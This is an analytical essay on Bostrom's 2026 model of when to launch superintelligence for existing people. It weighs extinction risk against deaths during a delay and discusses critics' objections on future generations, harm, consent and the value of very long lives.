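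The last row accounts for a commenter's point that AI might do worse than kill everyone, for example by keeping most people in permanent servitude to a few. If half of all failures lead to servitude and the rest to extinction, and a year of servitude is as bad as a good year is good, the average failure is one and a half times as bad as extinction, so the threshold falls by a third.

If the starting risk is 5 percent, launching immediately is best in every row, so that result is fairly robust as long as safety work removes only 10 percent of the risk a year. If safety work removes 20 percent a year and the death rate is realistic, the starting risk above which waiting is worthwhile is about 4 percent, so a short wait is better at 5 percent.

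Progress in safety is much harder to estimate than mortality. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and people wait 9.4 years because they expect to remove 10 percent of the remaining risk each year. If they actually remove only 1 percent a year, the basic model gives them an expected 612 years of life, compared with 700 for an immediate launch. If they remove 20 percent a year, they get 1,047 years, only 11 fewer than with the best wait. In this example, overestimating progress loses about eight times as many expected years as underestimating it.

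It helps to learn early how fast safety work is progressing. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 20 percent a year. If people have to fix the launch date in advance, the best delay is about six years, which gives a life expectancy of 848 years. If they learn the rate after two years, they can launch at once if it is slow or wait until about year seven if it is fast, which raises average life expectancy to 870 years. A pause with a review after two years is therefore better than one with a fixed end, provided the reviewers are prepared to end it when safety work is making little progress.

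People may also miss the best date because governments act late or a pause drags on. With a starting risk of 50 percent and progress of 10 percent a year, the basic model gives:

| Launch date | Expected remaining years |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 700 |
| Five years too early (after 4.4 years) | 863 |
| Best date (after 9.4 years) | 910 |
| Five years too late (after 14.4 years) | 882 |
| Twenty years too late (after 29.4 years) | 677 |

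Launching five years before or after the best date makes fairly little difference, though launching early is somewhat worse than launching late. Only a pause of more than about 28 years is worse than an immediate launch. Delaying far too long would do less harm if the death rate were lower.

If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best wait is eight months, but it adds less than one year to a life expectancy of 1,120 years, so taking it makes little difference. Waiting five years longer than that lowers life expectancy by about 34 years, or 3 percent. This loss is equivalent to about 190 million people missing out on the long life, which is more people than any war has killed, so a few years' difference in the wait can matter a great deal even where the life expectancy curve looks flat.

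### What the models leave open

Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He points out that nobody can simply choose the launch date, and that trying to reach the best date could lead to a much worse one, for instance if a pause pushed development into secret projects. He also treats the launch as a single event, although companies might release superintelligence in many small steps. He expects the main tradeoffs to hold anyway, which is plausible for the losses from waiting but less clear for the risk, since a gradual release might let people notice a problem and stop partway.

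The calculations leave out future generations, and they average over people whose best dates differ, such as the old and the young. Bostrom also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as whether AI systems could have interests that matter. In the forum version of the paper, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. When commenters attacked the person-affecting view, he replied that he wouldn't argue that it is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it is worth studying separately because it may be one part of a more complicated ethical view.

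Some readers still took the paper as a call for speed. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls it an argument for AI accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. His reading is fair for the years before a superintelligent system exists, because in many of Bostrom's scenarios the best plan is to build the system as fast as possible. It is less fair for the final step, where most of those scenarios include a pause.

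The formulas also apply to policies that governments adopt for other reasons. Restrictions on chip exports, taxes on data centres and laws that make layoffs harder would probably all slow AI a little. Bostrom suggests that anyone weighing such a measure should know whether the delay counts for or against it. With the death rate he uses and a starting risk of 10 percent, a year's delay would have to lower the risk by about 2.2 percentage points to count in the measure's favour. At a death rate of 1 percent, it would have to lower the risk by about 0.8 points.

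## Whose lives count, and whether a lost cure is a harm

Bostrom's waiting times depend on moral assumptions as well as on estimates of risk and mortality. Written out as an argument, the case for speed makes four of them:

- Only people who already exist count.
- A death from disease during a delay is as bad as a death caused by AI.
- A life of 1,400 years is worth nearly as much as its length suggests.
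- Developers and governments may expose everyone to the risk without asking them.

Someone who rejects even one of these can accept all of the arithmetic and still want a much longer delay.

### Lives that have not begun

The best-known argument for putting safety before speed is also Bostrom's. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many lives humanity loses by delaying space settlement. It assumes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10¹³ stars. An advanced civilisation might use each star to power computers that perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁷. That is enough for 10²⁵ simulated minds per star, or 10³⁸ altogether. If each mind lives for a century, a century's delay loses 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ every second.

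Bostrom's lower estimate counts only ordinary humans, so it doesn't depend on whether computers could host minds. With ten billion people around each star, our local supercluster would hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay in colonizing it would lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

These numbers seem to make speed overwhelmingly important, but Bostrom concluded the reverse. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people could realistically change the date of settlement by years or decades. If the stars stay usable for a billion years, a one-year delay loses a billionth of what they could support, while extinction loses all of it. Lowering existential risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year pause in AI would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by one in 100 million. (As the reference entry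 *Astronomical waste* points out, writers now mostly use the phrase for the loss from extinction, although Bostrom coined it for the loss from delay.)

The 2003 paper ends with a section on people who care only about existing lives. For them, extinction would cut about 40 years from each of some six billion lives, a disaster comparable to poverty or disease. But if some existing people might live long enough to share in a much better future, those who hold this view have a strong reason to want technology to advance quickly. They have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe, a tradeoff Bostrom calculated 23 years later.

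Haggstrom nevertheless finds the 2026 paper's narrow focus very uncharacteristic of Bostrom. He complains that Bostrom can answer any critic by saying that the recommendations aren't his, only the results of one perspective. He thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for what he publishes now and what he postpones. Bostrom wrote that he had planned to analyse the impersonal view too, but left it out because the paper was already long, and that he might never write that analysis.

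### The case for counting only the living

Almost any large decision changes who meets whom and when they have children, so it also changes who is later born. If superintelligence arrives in 2030, the people born in 2100 will be different individuals from those who would be born if it arrived in 2040. The timing makes neither group worse off, because with different timing that group wouldn't have existed. People who think an act can be wrong only if it is bad for someone therefore see no reason to prefer one group to the other, or to regret it if neither is born.

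One commenter on the 2026 paper objected to this view by applying it to the past. Suppose someone had offered the people of 1800 a machine with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone and a 50 percent chance of letting them all live for centuries. If only their own lives counted, they should have used it, despite the even chance that nobody alive today would ever have been born. The commenter compared the view to that of someone who will kill others to avoid dying. Another commenter, who shares some of Bostrom's sympathy for the view, called this unfair, saying that many people who hold it are trying to be as altruistic as possible and doubt that creating new happy people is the altruistic thing to do while existing people suffer.

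Bostrom defended his choice by pointing out that governments spend much less on storing nuclear waste and preventing climate change than on their current citizens, and often leave later generations with large debts. He thinks "benefit currently existing citizens" describes this behaviour less badly than equal concern for everyone who might ever live. His critic answered that climate policies cover decades and nuclear waste plans cover hundreds of years. The critic also argued that almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone alive stayed happy until they died.

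Surveys don't settle this. In a 2019 study, the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity with one that kills everybody. Most participants didn't consider the loss of the last 20 percent greater than the loss of the first 80, a result that a defender of the person-affecting view has cited. But when the researchers asked people to imagine a long future much better than the present, most considered extinction uniquely bad. Budgets and surveys are good evidence that people give distant generations much less weight than themselves, but poor evidence that they give them none.

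Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, leaves out the distant future for a different reason, which is that nobody can predict it. Experts disagree about what a housing policy will do over 20 years, so he doesn't believe claims about effects over billions of years. He also argues that the reasoning in *Astronomical Waste* fits an asteroid better than it fits AI. An asteroid could leave a lifeless planet, but AI systems that destroyed humanity would probably survive and could settle space themselves. He still calls such a takeover an absolute disaster for eight billion people.

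Whether that makes the long-term loss small depends on what the AI civilisation would be like. Its members might not be conscious, might suffer, or might care about nothing that people value. Barnett thinks the doubts about consciousness are confused, but he would have to be extremely confident for them not to matter. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that an AI civilisation would be as valuable as a human one and a 10 percent chance that it would be worth nothing. On Bostrom's reasoning from 2003, the reduction in risk needed to justify a ten-year pause would then rise from one in 100 million to one in ten million, which is still tiny.

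His doubts about prediction are more serious because they are a reason to distrust the whole calculation. The long-term effects of extinction are unusually predictable, since if no humans are left in 2100, there will be none in 3100. But a delay that only postponed a takeover by AI would not change the distant future much, and nobody knows whether that future would be good.

Barnett would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one. Both judgements are consistent with counting only living people. A ten-point reduction would save 800 million of them on average, far more than die in a year. A one-point reduction would save 80 million, fewer than AI would save in ten years if it could prevent even a quarter of deaths.

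### How small a weight changes the answer

Most people probably give future generations some weight between none and full. The basic model of launch timing can be extended to find how much weight would change the best time to launch. Suppose that the risk of extinction is 5 percent and that safety work removes a tenth of it each year. Under Bostrom's formula, it is then best to launch at once. A year's delay would reduce the risk of extinction by half a percentage point, but it would also lower the average life expectancy of people now alive by about 25 years, to 1,305.

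For the delay to break even, avoiding half a percentage point of extinction risk for the sake of later generations must be worth 25 years of life per living person. The future would have to be worth about 5,000 years of life per living person, or about 500 billion lives of 80 years in total. If there are more future lives than that, the delay can break even with each one counting for less. The table assumes 132 million births a year for as long as humanity survives. Its last column uses a death rate of 1 percent a year, which is more realistic than Bostrom's 2.5 percent.

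| How long humanity lasts if it avoids extinction | Future lives | Weight needed per future life | Weight needed at a 1% death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 132 billion | more than a full life | 80% |
| 10,000 years | 1.3 trillion | 38% | 8% |
| 1 million years | 132 trillion | 0.4% | 0.08% |
| One generation spread across the supercluster | 10²³ | 5 trillionths | 1 trillionth |

If humanity could last for a million years, someone who values a future person half a percent as much as a living one should prefer to delay launching AI. Evidence that governments care little about distant generations doesn't support an immediate launch in this example, because giving future people even that small weight is enough to favor waiting.

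Discounting makes much more difference. At 3 percent a year, a life that starts a century from now counts for about 5 percent of one that starts today. All future births, however long humanity lasts, then count for about as much as 4.4 billion births now. Even if future people otherwise have full weight, that is too little to reverse the result at Bostrom's death rate and only just enough at the 1 percent death rate. Whether a small concern for future people outweighs the deaths during a delay therefore depends mostly on whether that concern fades with time.

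### What living people want for others

A view that counts only living people can still give weight to the future, because living people want things for the world after their deaths. The critics who faulted Bostrom for ignoring what people want besides long and healthy lives had in mind wishes such as their children's happiness, the survival of humanity and living in a world they can understand. One critic said that the paper should have stated its central assumption more prominently. Bostrom replied, "More up front than in the title?", referring to the words "for Existing People". The critic answered that the title doesn't reveal the assumption, because existing people care about future people.

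The paper does discuss concern for relatives. An old woman might prefer a later launch than would suit her, for her grandchildren's sake, and a young man might prefer an earlier one for his parents' sake. Bostrom thinks the two effects roughly cancel out. That seems right for concern between people who are alive now, but not for concern for humanity's survival, because no opposite wish cancels it. Bostrom agreed that people want humanity to survive and that including this wish would require the analysis he had set aside. He was less worried about people's wish to understand their world, since most technology is already a mystery to its users and AI could explain things better.

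Another reader tested how much this omission matters. In this version of the model, people wait past the date that is best for themselves, until they have given up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent and safety work that removes a tenth of the risk each year, people who consider only themselves do best to wait eight months. Those who give up 10 percent wait almost 11 years, and the risk at launch falls from 18.6 percent to 6.3 percent. Ten percent is a large sacrifice, about 112 years out of 1,120, but people would mostly be giving up years that they don't have yet.

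Another objection was that a person-affecting planner might never launch. If the recommended wait is three years for the people alive today, it might be three years again for the people alive next year. It wouldn't be, because the recommended wait depends on the risk at the time of the decision, and safety work will have lowered that risk in the meantime.

### Whether blocking a cure harms the patient

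In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, a supporter of faster AI wrote that a pause would probably cause grave harm to billions of people by delaying medical progress. A critic objected to the word "harm", because patients can sue a factory whose pollution gave them cancer, but they can't sue a scientist who retired a year before finding the cure, or an agency that refused the scientist a grant. The supporter replied with the example of someone who stops a life-saving operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head. On this argument, a government that forces AI companies to stop would be more like the gunman than the retired scientist.

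The critic agreed that the gunman harms the patient but denied that force is the reason. A surgeon who walks out mid-operation uses no force and still harms the patient. Forcing a scientist to retire harms the scientist, but patients have no right to discoveries the scientist has not yet made. The critic later conceded that anyone who dies has suffered a harm, and argued only that the disease, not the regulator, is responsible for it. The critic also noticed that Bostrom writes of costs rather than harms. The choice of word matters because people demand a stronger justification for a policy that harms someone than for one that fails to help.

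A cost-benefit analyst can ignore this dispute, because a patient who dies with the delay but would have lived without it counts as a loss, whether or not the death is called a harm. This is a strength when a government has to compare policies that each leave somebody unprotected. If a health minister can pay for either an ambulance service or a vaccine, asking which patients the minister would be harming doesn't help.

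American courts rarely punish people for failing to rescue a stranger, but they take a harsher view of someone who obstructs a rescue. In *Soldano v. O'Daniels* (1983), a California court let the child of a man shot dead in a saloon sue a bar across the street, whose bartender had refused to call the police or to let a customer of the saloon phone them. Governments have more freedom to obstruct. The Abigail Alliance, named after a student who died of cancer after failing to get experimental drugs, sued the FDA for access to drugs that had passed only early safety trials. In 2007 a federal appeals court ruled that terminally ill patients have no constitutional right to such drugs.

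A pause in AI is further removed from its victims than either of these cases. The drugs don't exist yet, nobody can name the patients, and the government would be stopping an activity because it endangers other people. If a factory made a drug that saved 100 lives a year, but had a 10 percent chance each year of exploding and killing a town of 10,000, few people would accuse an inspector who closed it of killing the patients. But the inspector should still count the 100 lives, because if the chance of an explosion were one in a million, closing the factory would be a terrible mistake. People who favour slower AI can accept this. A writer for the blog Planned Obsolescence thinks AI development should ideally go much more slowly, but called the deaths that advanced technology could prevent an important objection that deserves a full hearing.

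The calculation can also include the distinction as a weight. In the earlier example, a one-year delay that eventually leads to 30 million deaths breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points. If someone regards a death caused by AI as five times as bad as a death that a delay fails to prevent, the break-even point falls to less than 0.08 percentage points. Bostrom and most others who do this arithmetic already count both kinds of death equally, which gives the 0.4 figure. Showing that a delay kills people in the fullest sense would therefore only answer those who want to give the deaths from delay less weight, and would not strengthen the calculated case for speed.

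### A certain death for some or a risk for all

The simplest test in Bostrom's paper favours launching superintelligence over never launching it at any risk of extinction up to 97 percent. A footnote adds that the catastrophe probability can, more generally, stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at the launch. Because the test counts people equally, it then also favours a launch that is certain to kill 97 percent of people and gives the other 3 percent very long lives. One reader thought the footnote undermined much of the argument.

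Nearly everyone would find a mass killing that left some survivors horrifying. Yet for anyone who cares even slightly about the future, it is better than a 97 percent chance that everybody dies, because the survivors could have children and rebuild. One reader concluded that people who accept the 97 percent gamble ought to accept the mass killing too.

Bostrom replied that the test was meant to show only that life expectancy would rise under the stated assumptions, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. He then gave two reasons for treating the cases differently. Killing a random part of the population may be worse than allowing technology to continue, even if the outcomes are equally good. Random selection is also unfair because it leaves some people dead and others with centuries to live, even though everyone had the same chance.

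The reader answered that the later models have the same problem with smaller numbers. If the starting risk is 50 percent and safety work removes 5 percent of it a year, the best time to launch under the basic formula is when the risk has fallen to 32 percent. A launch certain to kill 32 percent of humanity would be just as good in that model.

Bostrom's point about killing is plausible, but it weakens the case for speed elsewhere. If causing deaths is worse than allowing them, the deaths that developers cause by launching a dangerous system should count for more than the deaths from disease that a delay fails to prevent. The distinction gives a government that merely permits a launch a weaker reason for caution than it gives the developers.

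### How much a very long life is worth

Bostrom allows that extra years of life may be worth less and less, but he rejects what he calls the "full cup" view, on which dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond 70 adds little. On that view, young people have much to lose from an early launch and old people have little to gain. For example, a successful launch would raise a 20-year-old's chance of reaching 70 from 80 percent to about 96 percent. If reaching 70 is all that matters, the 20-year-old should accept an extinction risk of at most 17 percent, even if the alternative is never to launch.

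He thinks the idea is attractive mainly because old age now brings illness, loneliness and a bleak future. If medicine could restore an 80-year-old's health, and friends and family could expect to live as long, he sees no reason why further years should lose their value. He also cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 or older. More than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health, and people who answered on their behalf underestimated how much the patients valued their time. A year later, the surviving patients were even less willing to give up time.

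This is good evidence that sick old people want to live another year. It is weaker evidence of the value of the ninth century of a life, which nobody has experienced. The patients' reluctance to give up time for better health might also make them wary of an AI launch that could kill them.

Other readers questioned whether most people want very long lives. Many religious and traditional stories warn against pursuing immortality, and governments give little priority to slowing ageing. Bostrom argues that low public spending on distant generations shows that people care little about them. By the same reasoning, low spending on longevity shows that they care little about living for centuries. Low spending in either case may instead reflect doubt that the money would achieve anything.

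### The old, the sick and the poor

The best launch date for humanity as a whole is not the best for each person. In the basic model, with safety work that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, someone who expects to live ten more years should want a launch once the risk of extinction falls to 48 percent, while someone who expects to live 60 more should want to wait until it falls to 13 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the first would wait four months and the second almost 13 years. The real gap is probably wider, because a healthy 20-year-old has hardly any chance of dying in the next few years.

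People with poor lives also have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom therefore argues that the best date is earlier for prioritarians, who give extra weight to the worst off. He considers the objection that people in poor countries can wait longer because their populations are younger, but finds that they still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

It is less obvious how age itself should affect who counts as badly off. Bostrom compares several answers:

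| Who is badly off | Who gets extra weight | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|---|
| People with few years left | The old | Earlier |
| People who have lived few years so far | The young | Later |
| People whose whole lives will be short | In rich countries, mostly people around 80 | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
| People who may die before about 70 | The young | Later |

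He tests the second answer with a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 of a genetic disease. There is only one dose of a treatment that would let either of them live to 50. It seems wrong to him to favor the 10-year-old merely for having lived less. He thinks their claims are equal, or that the 20-year-old's is slightly stronger because that person will die sooner. The example is persuasive about people who would die at the same age, but less so when an 80-year-old and a 20-year-old want different launch dates, because the 80-year-old has already lived four times as long.

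The argument about poor people also assumes that they would receive the benefits. One commenter pointed out that, despite the discussion of distribution, the calculations always give everyone the longer life. A successful launch might leave some people without treatment for decades, as happened with HIV drugs in Africa, or give power to a few who care little about the rest. Someone who never received the treatments would face the full risk of extinction without the gain meant to justify it. Concern for the worst off is therefore a reason for speed only if there is good reason to expect the benefits to reach them.

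### Exposing people who have not agreed

Haggstrom thinks Bostrom's most serious omission is consent. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence, though he accepts that requiring everyone's agreement may be too much, since it would amount to a ban. He suspects that the average person, asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in exchange for a life of 1,000 years, would find the question absurd rather than answer 95, 20 or even 1 percent. Supporters of a fast launch could reply that people are confused about what they really want. Haggstrom accepts some paternalism, but he rejects taking a 95 percent risk of killing everyone to give people very long lives.

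Bostrom offers his analysis to help whoever decides, and he expects the actual decision to come out of processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate. He therefore thinks the main question may be how people with some influence should use that influence. In a footnote, he explains that people's stated preferences may differ from their interests because they have different beliefs about the risk, care about their grandchildren or future generations, or say what sounds respectable. Some of these are reasons to correct what people say. But caring about future generations is not a mistake, and an analyst who overrides that concern is no longer doing what the public wants.

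Haggstrom's claim about the average person is a guess, and recent polls offer only indirect evidence for it. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, 64 percent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only about 5 percent wanted it as quickly as possible. In the AP-NORC survey of September 2026, 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly. Neither question was about how much risk people would accept in return for longer lives, and both surveys covered only people in the United States. Still, the demand for proof of safety suggests that many people would accept only a very small risk.

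A delay also affects people who never agreed to it. Nobody has asked patients with fatal illnesses whether they are willing to wait, and most of them would be in the minority in a worldwide vote, because the median person is only a little over 30. Barnett adds that governments usually need coercion to slow a technology, and he prefers a presumption in favour of the freedom to innovate. That presumption is much weaker when innovators put everyone at risk than when they risk only their own lives and money. People ordinarily accept limits on freedom, such as speed limits, when an activity endangers others.

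Requiring consent for a launch but not for a delay is easiest to defend on the grounds that a mistaken launch can't be reversed. If a majority wrongly chooses to wait, some people die who could have lived, but the survivors can still change their minds. This justifies a higher standard for launching, but waiting is still morally serious, because the patients' deaths can't be reversed either. Voters would also need a proposal they could understand. Nobody knows the true probability of catastrophe, so they could not give informed consent to a particular number, but they could consent to a rule. For example, the rule could require independent assessors to judge the risk to be below 1 percent, and could come up for review every two years.
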